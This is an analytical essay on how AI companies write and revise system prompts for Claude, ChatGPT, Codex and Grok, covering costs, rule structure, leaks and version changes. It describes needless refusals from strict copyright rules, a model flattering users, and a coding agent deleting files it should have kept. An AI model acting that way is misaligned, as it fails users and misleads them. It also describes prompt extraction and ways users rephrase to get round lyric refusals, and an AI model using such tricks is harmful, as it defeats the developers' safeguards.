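Fable 5.2 is cheaper, at $8 per million tokens, or $0.20 per million read from the cache, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If the app loaded all of the model's leaked file, it would come to about 238,000 tokens. That would cost $1.91 uncached or just under $0.05 from the cache, and fill nearly a quarter of the context window.

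These are prices for outside customers, and Anthropic presumably pays less to run its own app. Even at these prices, developers have little financial reason to keep prompts short. A twenty-word rule is about 30 tokens, and including it in a million requests costs $7.50 at the cached price for Fable 5.1.

### Configuration or values

Patsakis and colleagues argue that a prompt is closer to a configuration file, the list of settings that control how a program runs, and that the common reading of leaked prompts as evidence of what a company really believes is a mistake. The word counts support their argument, as does their own labelling of 236 of the 407 files as purely operational.

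For chat assistants, however, Patsakis and colleagues labelled 152 of the 155 prompts "caution" or "truth-seeking", meaning that the text takes a recognisable stance on how the assistant should treat risk or truth. They labelled every prompt for a coding agent, autonomous agent, app builder or search tool operational. The claim that prompts are configuration therefore holds much better for agents than for the assistants that most people use.

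Word counts are also a poor measure of importance. Patsakis and colleagues acknowledge that one sentence can be decisive, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* makes the same point with the two-word instruction "be harmless". A tool definition has to be long because the model needs the name and format of every input, whereas a developer can forbid something in a sentence.

The Fable 5 prompt, for example, had a paragraph telling Claude not to encourage people to rely on it or keep talking to it. The paragraph was only about 80 words long, less than half a percent of the leaked copy, but it concerned how an assistant should treat lonely or distressed people, which is a question of values. Breunig noticed that it was missing from Fable 5.1.

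The operating instructions also contain many value judgements. Breunig quotes the rules on which financial details Claude may store in its memory. It may not store salary, debts or savings balances, but the Fable 5.1 version lets it store rent, the user's bank and how often they get paid. A program that sorts paragraphs by vocabulary could reasonably classify these rules as memory instructions, but they are also a privacy policy. 新智元 reports that the manual for phoning restaurants in the Fable 5.2 file requires Claude to begin by saying that it is an AI calling on behalf of a user. One study would probably count that rule as tool text, and the other would count it as openness about being an AI.

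A prompt's word count doesn't include the model's training or any separate safeguards, so a small share for safety doesn't show that a company cares little about it. Fable 5.2, for example, has separate safeguards that flag many questions about biology and cybersecurity and send them to less capable models. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains Claude to handle conversations about self-harm, and reads the prompt's line on the subject as an extra nudge for cases where a model trained to please people might agree with something dangerous.

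So most of a prompt's text can be configuration, and the prompt can still contain important decisions about values. We can't tell from either description how much any of the text affects the replies. Patsakis and colleagues studied only the prompts' text and leave open whether differences between prompts change what the deployed models do.

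## How the instructions are written

Anthropic wrote the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 in ordinary paragraphs and labelled each block, so it's easy to read from start to finish. The prompt has ten blocks inside an outer wrapper, with a single sentence after them. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German-language page that gives the prompt in English, dates the text 1 September 2026.

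### One prompt from top to bottom

The prompt opens with product facts: it identifies the model as Claude Fable 5.1, names the other current models and lists the products that use them. A model can't reliably learn these facts from training, which ends before its release. In the prompt for Opus 5, the same block includes a notice that Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 for almost three weeks because of US export controls, and adds that Claude knows about the suspension only from this notice. Willison (2026) quotes the notice as a way of preventing wrong answers. For questions about prices or message limits, Anthropic has Claude say it doesn't know and point to the support site, so nobody has to edit the prompt when a price changes.

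The block on refusals is the longest, at roughly 1,400 words. It starts with a broad permission, that Claude "can discuss virtually any topic factually and objectively", and then sets limits. Child safety comes first and is the only subject for which Anthropic puts orders in capitals. Under one of the child-safety rules, Claude should refuse a request if it notices that it is reinterpreting the request to make it acceptable. Under another, it should state the principle behind a refusal but not which words triggered it, because naming them would teach people how to rephrase.

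The instructions then cover weapons, illegal drugs, malicious code, copyrighted works and writing about real public figures. Claude refuses to advise on drug doses but lists signs of overdose and dangerous interactions, and it can refer people to DanceSafe, TripSit or PsychonautWiki. Willison ran a script over every earlier Claude prompt on record and found that these were the first links to sites other than Anthropic's.

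A single paragraph then covers legal and financial questions. Claude is supposed to give the facts a person needs to make a decision, avoid confident recommendations and note that it is not a lawyer or financial adviser.

The block on tone and formatting contains instructions to be warm and brief, and covers swearing, bullet points and a few favourite words. It also reminds Claude to check that a file the user mentions is there, because users sometimes forget to upload it. Under the short block on tool use that follows, Claude has to give the answer in a sentence or two after its last tool call, rather than just replying "Done."

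The block on user wellbeing is about 950 words long, and together with the block on refusals it makes up around half of the prompt. Most of the wellbeing block concerns self-harm, eating disorders, psychosis and experiences with crisis services. Its rules are very specific. For instance, if a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no precise diet or exercise figures for the rest of the conversation. Claude should also refer people to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of an older helpline, NEDA, which has permanently closed. The model's training data presumably still contains many pages that recommend NEDA.

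Anthropic then describes reminders that it may send to Claude during a conversation, for example when a classifier, a separate program, flags certain content. One of the six kinds helps Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations, which suggests that the model sometimes loses track of them. The block adds that genuine reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions, so Claude should be wary of text in a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic and encourages it to act against its values.

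In the block on even-handedness, Anthropic tells Claude to treat a request to argue for a position as a request for the best case its defenders would make. Claude should present it as their case and end with opposing views, even when it agrees with the position. It may decline to share its opinions on contested political topics or to give one-word answers to complicated questions. In the next block, on mistakes and criticism, Anthropic tells Claude to take responsibility for its errors without apologizing excessively.

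The last block gives the current date and the end of June 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. It also contains instructions for Claude to warn that its information may be out of date and to suggest a web search for current news. The sentence after the wrapper, which states that Claude's outputs "are reasonably concise", repeats the tone block's instruction to be concise. This sentence has its own label, tone_preference, so it may be a setting that Anthropic's software fills in.

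### How a rule is put together

Anthropic describes Claude in the third person throughout its prompt, writing that Claude "uses a warm tone" where another developer might write "use a warm tone". Anthropic doesn't explain why in the prompt. A description may suit a program that continues text, because it gives the model a character to stay consistent with. It also makes facts and instructions harder to tell apart. "Claude is honest by default" reads like a fact about the model, while other sentences begin "Claude should", and Anthropic doesn't say whether one wording is more binding than the other.

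Many of the rules have exceptions. Claude should not swear "unless the person asks or curses a lot themselves", and even then should swear only rarely. The model has to judge how much swearing counts as a lot. Where Anthropic wants no exceptions, it sometimes addresses a likely excuse in the rule itself. For example, Claude should refuse to write malicious code "even with an ostensibly good reason such as education".

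Some rules come with a reason. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the June prompt for Fable 5, which told Claude, without giving a reason, to write reports and explanations without bullets or much bold text. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed this rule and added another, that Claude uses no formatting in friendly or emotional chats because formatting "lends a more formal and professional tone". Giving the reason improves the model's chance of handling a case that the rule doesn't mention, such as a request for help with a letter of condolence.

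Breunig partly blames the old, unexplained rule for how Fable 5 and Opus 5 write, which he describes as bulleted lists squeezed into dense paragraphs. The rule might explain Fable 5's writing, but it doesn't explain Opus 5's. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the published prompt for Opus 5 already had the relaxed wording on 24 July, when that model's archive begins. If Opus 5 writes the same way without the strict rule, the cause is more likely to be training, or text that Anthropic hasn't published.

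Explicit rankings are rarer. The Opus 5 prompt clearly ranks priorities for conversations with people in crisis, where Claude "prioritizes their wellbeing over completing the task as asked". The stated reason is that a fluent, relevant answer can still do harm. The same prompt says that Claude declines only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", but also tells it to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. These instructions conflict when a user asks for a limerick about a senator's haircut, which carries no such risk, and the prompt doesn't state which one takes priority.

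Anthropic also bans Claude from using the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which "come off as disingenuous". Breunig calls this a hot fix (a correction rule) and guesses that the habit was hard to train out or was reported too late. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* recounts how the company used the same technique on a stranger habit, adding a line about goblins to the instructions for its coding agent Codex.

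In the two later versions of the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic banned sentence patterns as well as single words, including asides between dashes and "not X, but Y". These patterns are harder to detect, because a simple text search finds every "honestly" but can't reliably identify a sentence that withholds its point until after a colon. Anthropic doesn't follow its own advice. It fills the Opus 5 prompt with asides between dashes, and in the Fable 5.1 prompt it tells Claude to acknowledge someone's bad experience "proportionately and genuinely". Claude therefore reads thousands of words in a style it is told to avoid, which will partly undermine the rule if it picks up style from its prompt.

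Numbers can also make a rule precise. In the leaked copies that Breunig compared, the Fable 5 prompt had a guideline of one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The Fable 5.1 copy replaces these numbers with "as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more". Breunig suggests that the older model may have followed the numbers too literally, or that the newer one had more training on searches. It is easy to check whether a model followed a number, but any fixed number will be wrong for some questions. General guidance avoids that problem but depends on the model's judgement.

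The date can't be written in advance, so Anthropic puts a placeholder called currentDateTime near the end of the prompt and its software fills in the value. Willison points out that this position makes sense for caching. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex also puts changing information at the end. If the user moves to another folder during a session, Codex adds a new message instead of editing the old one. Because of an early bug, Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses.

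In the Claude app, the saving may be smaller than the published text suggests. According to the model's output in Willison's test, blocks for tools and features follow the core prompt, and the software would have to process those blocks again whenever the date changes. This would be trivial once a day, but if the placeholder includes the time, as its name implies, it could happen in every new conversation.

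### The rules on lyrics and characters

About half of the refusals block, nearly 700 words, covers copyrighted works. Claude may not quote any part of a song lyric, poem, book or article. Anthropic lists several ways people might try to get around this, such as asking for only the chorus or the melody note by note, or pasting in lines one at a time and calling the song their own. After one refusal, Claude must keep refusing narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation, and offer to describe or analyse the work instead.

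Claude may reproduce lyrics and poems first published before 1929. It must rely on its own knowledge of the date, whatever the user says, and refuse if it is unsure. The cutoff is out of date, since works published in 1929 and 1930 have entered the public domain in the United States too. The ban on quoting even part of a newer work is also stricter than US law, which often permits a short quotation for criticism or comment. Anthropic may have accepted some needless refusals because a fixed date and a flat ban are easier for a model to apply than a legal test.

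Similar rules apply to pictures, including those Claude draws by writing code. It doesn't copy artworks, album covers or logos, and it doesn't draw known characters, even in a new pose or style. If a description clearly identifies a character, Claude treats it as if the user had named the character. When it declines, it names the character once and moves on to what it can offer. It doesn't say which features it is leaving out or what would make a drawing closer to the original. Anthropic had already taken this approach to child safety, where Claude stays cautious after a refusal and doesn't explain where the limit is.

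In the next example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, without mentioning Sonic, and Claude responds with a skateboarding axolotl. Anthropic explains that Claude recognises the character from the description, declines in one sentence and supplies an unrelated design "rather than a disguised variant". Without this explanation, the model could learn the wrong lesson from the example, for instance that axolotls are the approved substitute for hedgehogs.

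In another example, a user asks for the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*. Claude declines and offers an original cover or a discussion of the composition instead. This example has no rationale and fits the rules poorly. Claude presents the alternatives in a numbered list, although the tone block says it never uses bullet points when declining a task. It also proposes a cover "in a similar spirit" with "bold, bright, hand-painted colors", which comes close to describing the real one. If the model gives examples more weight than rules, it will learn to do what the rules forbid.

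Willison doubts that the timing of the section was a coincidence. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) reports that units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic late on Friday 28 August. The new prompt is dated the following Tuesday. CADE Project's *Music publishers sue Anthropic over use of copyrighted lyrics in AI training* counts thirty-five publishers among the plaintiffs. They allege that Anthropic copied their works to train Claude and that Claude can reproduce lyrics in its replies. An instruction in the prompt could make Claude reproduce lyrics less often, but it can't change how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic has not said why it added the section.

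The prompt's ban on writing out melodies note by note supports Willison. Few people are likely to have asked a chatbot for that, but the complaint covers sheet music as well as lyrics, according to Claims Journal's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training* (2026).

But Anthropic had faced such lawsuits for years without adding a lyrics section. Brittain's *Music publishers sue AI company Anthropic over song lyrics* reports a 2023 case that Universal and two other publishers brought over at least 500 songs. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) describes another from January. The Fable 5 prompt, published in June after both suits, has no rules on lyrics. The Opus 5 prompts from October and November have none either, though a company reacting to a lawsuit would have had just as much reason to include them then. The music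 case also doesn't explain the rules on drawings. Willison thinks Fable may have become good enough at drawing for this to matter. The lawsuit could still have sped up work on a text that Anthropic was already preparing.

Willison's attempt at the banner request shows how closely a model can follow an example. The app repeated the 38-word example reply except for one word, describing the axolotl as "blazing" across the letters instead of "grinding". It then offered to add the boy's name or age, or change the colours.

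A single trial can't show how often this happens. Even if the model copied the example in only 5% of conversations, Willison could have seen it in his one trial. He also used the exact request from the prompt, for which the example is the obvious answer, so the result doesn't show that the rationale failed. Copying would be a bigger problem if it spread to other requests. Willison wonders whether Fable 5.1 is now slightly more likely to bring up axolotls in general. Someone could test this by asking the model for a made-up party animal a few hundred times through the API, with the example in half of the prompts, and comparing how often it picks an axolotl with and without the example.

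### How other developers write

OpenAI may have used a number to control the length of GPT-5's replies. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked the model for the date through the API and got the right answer, although he hadn't supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French. Tommy Hughes then extracted what appeared to be the hidden text, which sets "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale from 1 (the bare minimum) to 10 (as much detail as possible). Any request from the user or developer about length overrides this default.

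Willison couldn't confirm the text but suspects it is accurate because similar wording had appeared in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. When he asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity" setting, without mentioning a number, it replied that the current value was about 3 out of 10. Bolin writes that OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message and ranks that message above the developer's. This supports part of the account, but Bolin's article doesn't include the wording.

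A setting like this lets a company adjust the length of replies by changing one digit. The extracted text describes only the two ends of the scale, so OpenAI has probably trained the model on what the values in between mean. The same text includes the line "Juice: 64" with no explanation, which would be useless to a model that hadn't been trained on the term. Anthropic's phrase "reasonably concise" needs no special training but is much vaguer.

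The style of ChatGPT's own prompt is known only from leaks, such as *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A*, a copy from September 2025 that Zei33 posted on GitHub. The copy is incomplete because several of the tool sections have a summary, or a note that the original had more rules, in place of the text. Only the other passages can be used to judge style.

Those passages address the model directly and sometimes in capitals, as in "YOU DO NOT have a hidden chain of thought". A bulleted list describes the personality, with a short heading for each item, such as "Curiosity first". One point about thought experiments appears twice in almost the same words. The rule on lyrics is a single sentence that appears near the top and again near the end: "Do not reproduce song lyrics or any other copyrighted material, even if asked." Because the ban is limited to copyrighted material, OpenAI doesn't need to specify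 a cut-off year, but the prompt gives the model no guidance on tricks such as pasting in a song line by line. The current date is also close to the top, so the cache for everything after it would expire once a day, which would matter little for a service that size.

The published instructions for Codex are terser. In two sentences of the file for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to search files with a program called rg because it is "much faster than alternatives like grep", and to use something else if rg isn't installed. Rules like this suit coding agents because the model can check whether a program is installed, whereas it has no comparable way to check whether a user is in distress.

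The leaked copy of Grok's prompt in *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025) begins "You are Grok 3 built by xAI" and immediately lists things the model can do, such as analysing posts on X. This copy dates from 4 May 2025, almost two weeks before xAI published its prompts, and its opening lines match the official text, which Volcengine translated. That is a small sign that leaks from companies other than Anthropic can be accurate. xAI also describes character in very few words. According to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, its instructions describe Grok as "extremely skeptical".

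xAI and Anthropic also handle some conditions differently. xAI's software drops the line about searching when search is off. In the later Opus 5 prompts, the guidance on children's medicines has one instruction for when web search is available and another for when it isn't, so the model reads both and has to choose. xAI's method saves tokens and removes a chance for error, but it works only for facts that the software already has. No template can determine whether a chat has become emotional or a drawing looks too much like Sonic, so Anthropic has to put those conditions into words and rely on the model to apply them.

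## How prompts change from one release to the next

Anthropic writes a revised prompt for each new Claude model and sometimes edits the prompt of a model already in use. Outsiders find out what changed by running a diff, which lists the words added and removed between two versions.

Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) marks changed text, but the markers don't show deleted sentences, and the first prompt for a new model has no markers. A reader who relied on them would miss most of the changes described below.

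Willison fills this gap with Git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code. He keeps one file for each family of Claude models and one for each model, and dates every version by when Anthropic published it. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, then summarises each set of changes. He uses another company's model mainly because the text of Claude's own prompt might influence Claude's summary of it.

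Coding agents leave a more complete record because they run on the user's computer and old versions stay available for download. Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, collected the prompts of Claude Code from version 1.0.0 onwards. The program fills in parts of the text only when it runs, so he couldn't read the full prompts from the file. He disabled the check that stops outdated versions from starting, sent "hello" to each version, and recorded everything it transmitted to Anthropic. His copies include the tool definitions and the text that the program adds to the user's first message. Unlike most leaked chat prompts, they don't depend on a model repeating its own instructions.

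### How much of the text changes

Patsakis and colleagues measured turnover, the number of words added plus the number removed, between consecutive versions in five series of prompts. A replaced word counts twice, so changing "keep answers short" to "keep answers brief" gives a turnover of two words, although the prompt stays the same length.

| Series | Source of the texts | Mean turnover per step (words) |
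|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Published | 1,319 |
| Claude Opus | Published | 1,424 |
| Claude | Leaked | 15,049 |
| ChatGPT | Leaked | 9,632 |
| Grok | Leaked | 1,940 |

Anthropic's recent published prompts are about 3,000 words long. If every change were a replacement, a turnover of 1,400 words would mean Anthropic rewrote around a quarter of such a prompt at each step.

Seven of the eleven steps in the published Sonnet series were edits to the prompt of a model already in use, since Anthropic's index lists twelve versions for only five Sonnet models. A new model probably brings a bigger rewrite than the average suggests. In August 2026, Anthropic stated in its index that each model from the 4.6 generation onwards has a single entry, because each model name now refers to one fixed version of the model. But by November it had revised the prompt for Opus 5.

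Patsakis and colleagues also report mean net changes of 362 words per step for Sonnet and 585 for Opus. These can't be average growth, because eleven steps of 362 words would add almost 4,000 words, and the last Sonnet prompt in the series has only 2,882. The researchers may have averaged the size of each change, whether the prompt grew or shrank.

### Why the leaked series is a poor history

The leaked Claude series has more than ten times the turnover of the published ones. Some of this difference is expected because the leaked copies that Patsakis and colleagues matched with official prompts were on average 6.6 times as long. If all of the text changed at the same rate, the extra length alone would bring the leaked series' turnover to about 9,000 words per step.

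The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in how people captured the prompts. The leaked copies change most between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with almost 17,000 words added and almost 10,000 removed. The older file has 14,190 words, so about 70% of it would have had to be removed in ten weeks. Over the same period, the published prompt grew by 859 words.

More than 10,000 of the added words are about tools. But when Willison asked Claude to list its tools shortly after the release of Opus 4.7, he believed the list hadn't changed since Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have rewritten the tool descriptions and kept the names. More likely, one person's capture of the prompt included fuller tool definitions than another's.

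The two leaked copies of the Opus 4.6 prompt that Lin and colleagues compared differ in length by roughly 19,000 words, more than the average change in length between consecutive versions in the leaked series. Someone who mistook the two copies for successive releases would wrongly conclude that the prompt had been heavily rewritten.

Patsakis and colleagues therefore treat the leaked series as evidence of how unstable the leaks are. The published series has the opposite weakness because it leaves out the tool definitions and any changes to them, so the turnover of the whole prompt is probably higher than 1,400 words.

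### The life of a correction rule

Developers typically add a correction rule to the prompt when somebody notices a fault too late to fix it in training. After they train the next model to avoid the fault, they remove the rule.

The best-known example concerns counting letters. Language models read text as tokens, so they receive a word such as "strawberry" as one or a few pieces instead of ten letters, and they used to miscount its r's. The prompt for Claude 3.7 included an instruction to think step by step when counting words or letters. Breunig (2025) found that the prompt for Claude 4 no longer contained this instruction or the other correction rules he had identified, including one against hackneyed imagery in poems. He then asked Claude 4 to count the r's in "strawberry", and it answered correctly.

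Breunig concludes that Anthropic had almost certainly dealt with these faults through post-training. The two prompts show only that Anthropic removed the line, and his test shows only that the new model could manage one famous example without it. By 2025, that example had been discussed so widely that a model could have learned the answer from web pages without getting any better at counting. A fairer test would use obscure words and also try them on Claude 3.7 without the line, since the old model might have passed too.

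A new correction rule in the Claude 4 prompt told the model never to begin by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating. Breunig connects this rule to an update about a month earlier that had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. He thinks Anthropic had no time left to train against the same fault and used the prompt instead. The timing fits, but Anthropic didn't give a reason, and Claude may have had the habit already. The prompt that Anthropic published for Fable 5 in June 2026 contains nothing about opening with praise and no longer includes the 2024 ban on "Certainly".

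Some rules return in later prompts. In 2026 Breunig traced nine rules through the prompts for Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. They included bans on emojis and on actions between asterisks, advice to search before answering, and bans on "honestly", "straightforward" and "actually". He found that training often made a rule permanently unnecessary, but that the models' use of the three banned words was a regression, a fault that had returned after a fix.

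Willison's diff and Anthropic's published texts are enough to follow a few rules through 2026:

| Rule | Opus 4.6 (Feb) | Opus 4.7 (Apr) | Fable 5 (June) | Fable 5.1 (Sept) | Opus 5 (Nov) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid "honestly" and similar words | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No actions between asterisks | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Keep replies focused and concise | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
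| Don't ask a departing user to stay | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In April, Willison presumed that Anthropic had removed the first two rules because the new model no longer misbehaved in those ways. He may well have been right about the asterisks, since that rule stayed out. The ban on "honestly" was back by September, with a reason that was missing from the 4.6 version.

This pattern doesn't prove that Anthropic trained the habit away and that it then returned. Fable and Opus are separate lines of models, so the September rule could be a response to a new model that developed the habit independently. Anthropic might also have dropped the ban in April to simplify the prompt, then restored it after users complained. To check, researchers could give Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1 the same few hundred questions through the API, where the app's prompt is absent, and count how often each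 writes "honestly". If the habit went away and came back, Opus 4.7 should use the word less than the other two.

The rule on concise replies was similarly added in Opus 4.7, dropped from Fable 5 and restored in Fable 5.1. It is harder to believe that training made this rule unnecessary, because Anthropic would have had to train out the wordiness within two months and then see it return within another three.

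### The same cycle in a coding agent

Claude Code's prompt had similar cuts in September 2025, when version 2.0 was released with a new model, Sonnet 4.5. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), the system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169, with seven lines added and 26 removed. The tool definitions shrank from 869 lines to 851, and 70 of the 88 lines removed belonged to a discontinued tool for editing several parts of a file at once.

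Many of the surviving rules became milder. The old prompt required answers of fewer than four lines, while the new one describes a concise response as "generally less than 4 lines". Anthropic had told the model that one-word answers were best, but now added that it should still give complete information. It also deleted a rule, written in capitals, against adding any comments to code.

The rules for Git became stricter. Version 1 banned changing Git's settings, while version 2.0 has a safety protocol that includes bans on irreversible commands and on overwriting the main copy of a project, with exceptions in some cases if the user asks. According to the article, these rules look like responses to real incidents. Zechner makes a similar guess about an instruction Anthropic removed earlier, which told Claude Code to clean up temporary files it no longer needed. He supposes Anthropic removed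 it because it led the model to delete files it should have kept.

Zechner also found the same ban on emojis added to the main prompt and to the descriptions of two tools for changing files. He reports that the ban doesn't always work but that things are improving. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, later gave a reason for such repetition in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). He explains that earlier models sometimes needed an instruction repeated, or gave more weight to instructions near the end of the text. Anthropic could delete the duplicates with newer models.

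Shihipar also confirms the last stage of the cycle that Breunig had inferred from the outside, in the case of a rule about code comments. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic told them to write none by default, even though it knew this was sometimes the wrong instruction. Newer models have better judgement, and Anthropic now tells them to write code that matches the code around it. The wording Shihipar quotes is gentler than the ban in version 1, so Anthropic seems to have softened or reintroduced the rule before dropping it again.

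### New policies, new facts and an unexplained deletion

Correction rules account for only some of the changes. Others come from new features or policies, or from events after the model's training.

Over several releases, Anthropic has told Claude to do more before checking with the user. It told Claude 3.7 to offer a web search when one might help, and Claude 4 to search immediately for anything time-sensitive. Breunig guesses that Anthropic did this because more people were using Claude for searches, though better search tools would also explain the change. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic extended this approach to requests that leave out minor details. Claude should make a reasonable attempt straight away because, according to the prompt, the user wants "not to be interviewed first". It should also use a tool to find missing information, such as the user's location or calendar, before asking for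 it, and finish any task it starts.

These instructions had their own block in the Opus 4.7 prompt. The block doesn't appear in the published prompt for Fable 5, where the only related sentence is about trying to answer an ambiguous question before asking for clarification. Anthropic may have trained the behaviour into the model or moved the text to one of the unpublished blocks.

Anthropic also greatly expanded the child-safety section for Opus 4.7 and labeled its instructions critical. Under one new rule, Claude must treat the rest of the conversation with extreme caution after refusing a request on child-safety grounds. Later prompts have continued to diverge. The November prompt for Opus 5 has one child-safety rule that the published Fable prompts lack, and it omits two of theirs. Either the models need different corrections, or Anthropic doesn't copy every new rule into all of its prompts.

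The Opus 4.7 prompt also added the rule against giving precise diet figures to people who show signs of disordered eating, and let the model decline to give one-word answers on contested subjects. Willison links the second change to a popular trick in which people press a chatbot for a yes or no on a controversial question and post a screenshot.

Some changes only explain or relax an existing rule. The Fable 5.1 prompt gives a reason for leaving formatting out of friendly conversations, and its list of formatting rules is about 115 words long, down from 160 in Fable 5. Anthropic dropped the minimum length for a bullet point and the ban on bullets in reports, and added that Claude must always comply when a user asks for minimal formatting. Breunig attributes this kind of adjustment to the need to serve so many different users with one text.

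Notices about recent events stay in the prompts until a new model's training covers those events. Opus 4.6 needed a notice identifying the US president, but Opus 4.7 did not. The notice about export controls in the Opus 5 prompt, which Willison quoted in August, was still there in November. Fable 5.1, whose reliable knowledge runs to the end of June 2026, has no such notice in its published prompt. The suspension of access began on 12 June and ended on 1 July, so the model's training could cover most of it, though probably not the restoration.

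The most discussed deletion is in the section on user wellbeing. In the prompt for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that Claude doesn't want to foster over-reliance on itself or encourage people to keep engaging with it. Anthropic told Claude to recognise when someone needed other sources of support, never to thank people merely for reaching out or ask them to keep talking, and to avoid repeating that it was willing to continue. Anthropic left this whole paragraph out of its September prompt for Fable 5.1.

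Anthropic kept a related rule elsewhere in the prompt, under which Claude doesn't ask users to stay or try to get another message out of them when they are ready to leave. Several rules still have Claude suggest a professional or a trusted person. But the published text no longer addresses users who show no sign of leaving and rely on Claude more and more.

Breunig would like to see the data behind the decision to drop the rules. His best case is that they made Claude end conversations too abruptly, and his worst is that they reduced how much people used the product. Two more ordinary explanations fit the texts equally well. Anthropic may have trained the behaviour into Fable 5.1 and dropped the paragraph for the same reason it dropped the advice on counting letters. Or it may have moved the rules elsewhere, as it did with the instructions for ending abusive conversations, which seemed to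 have been deleted until Willison asked the model about them.

The omission is less likely to be an accident, because the November prompt for Opus 5 lacks the paragraph too. The training explanation would be the easiest to test. If it is right, Fable 5.1 should rarely thank lonely users for reaching out or invite them to keep talking when they use it through the API. Frequent invitations would count against that explanation, but they wouldn't show whether Anthropic was worried about abrupt endings or about losing users.

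### Stale facts and opposed instructions

Model names, dates and web addresses in a prompt can go out of date. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) described Opus 4.8 as "the newest Claude model, and the most advanced model publicly available". That description was out of date twelve days later, when Fable 5 overtook Opus 4.8.

Anthropic updates old prompts after newer models come out. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* lists Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among the current models, though both came out long after Opus 4.7, and calls Opus 4.7 a model from an earlier generation. Such updates can easily leave outdated statements in place. The November prompt for Opus 5 says that the app may redirect some questions from Fable to Opus 5 and that users may find this confusing because "it's very recent!", although the Fable models had been out for five months by then.

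The same passage quotes an Anthropic blog post about the launch of Fable 5, which names Opus 5 as the model that takes over. But Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates the first Opus 5 prompt to 24 July, six weeks after that launch, and the June prompt for Fable 5 lists Opus 4.8 as the latest Opus. Somebody probably updated the name later, in either the blog post or the quotation.

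Patsakis and colleagues searched all 407 of their files for web addresses, dates, version numbers, model names and references to outside software, all of which can go stale. The leaked prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent had the most matches, with 922. Such totals exaggerate the work of updating a prompt. In this one, 753 of the matches were model names, but there were only 15 different names, and a developer could replace every instance of a name with a single command. Phrases like "very recent" are harder to find because they contain no name or date to search for.

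The researchers also looked for instructions that pull in opposite directions:

| Pair of instructions in the same file | Files | Share of 407 |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise; be thorough or write at length | 286 | 70% |
| Avoid lists; use lists, tables or similar formatting | 116 | 29% |
| Ask clarifying questions; don't ask | 85 | 21% |
| Follow a safety policy; produce unrestricted content | 15 | 4% |

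As Patsakis and colleagues caution, finding both kinds of language in one file doesn't prove that the instructions conflict. For example, the Fable 5.1 prompt calls for a high-level summary from Claude unless the user specifically requests an in-depth explanation. That sentence mentions both short and long answers but makes clear when each applies. Longer files are also more likely to contain both kinds of language, perhaps in the descriptions of two unrelated tools. The count of 286 is therefore an upper limit on the real conflicts of this type that the search terms can find.

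Some conflicts arise only when instructions from different sources are combined. Shihipar reports finding requests in records of Anthropic's own use of Claude Code that gave the model both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The system prompt, the user's message and separate instruction files for particular jobs contradicted each other. He says Claude can generally work out what the user wants, but has to think more carefully first. A program that checks only the system prompt would miss these conflicts.

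Edits can also introduce duplicates. Zechner found that Anthropic had shortened a security rule in Claude Code's prompt and then included the new version twice. The repetition may have been deliberate, given how older models behaved, but the diff would look the same if it were a mistake.

Patsakis and colleagues recommend treating prompts like software, with tracked versions, automatic checks for stale references and contradictions, and tests after every change. Ready-made checkers are of limited use so far. The researchers ran one called PromptLint, which flagged overlong sentences in 95% of the files. Its count of long sentences rose almost exactly in line with file length, and it split up lists and code differently from an ordinary readability tool, so the rule measured little more than prompt length.

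Developers rarely describe how they manage their system prompts. In a piece published by O'Reilly, Breunig wondered what software Anthropic uses to track versions, whether it adds correction rules one at a time or in tested batches, and whether it ever rewrites the prompt from scratch.

### Shorter prompts for newer models

In July 2026 Anthropic nearly started again with Claude Code's system prompt. Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of it for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". He also advises developers to give fewer examples. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, he said that examples constrain these models because they are more imaginative than the examples.

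OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly recommends describing the result and its limits, and leaving the model to choose the steps. For instance, a customer-service prompt might require a decision based on the available policy and account data without specifying which record to open first. The guide warns against copying every instruction from an older prompt, because the detailed procedures that earlier models needed to stay on track can add noise or make answers mechanical with GPT-5.5. It advises developers to save words such as "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions, and otherwise to explain how to decide.

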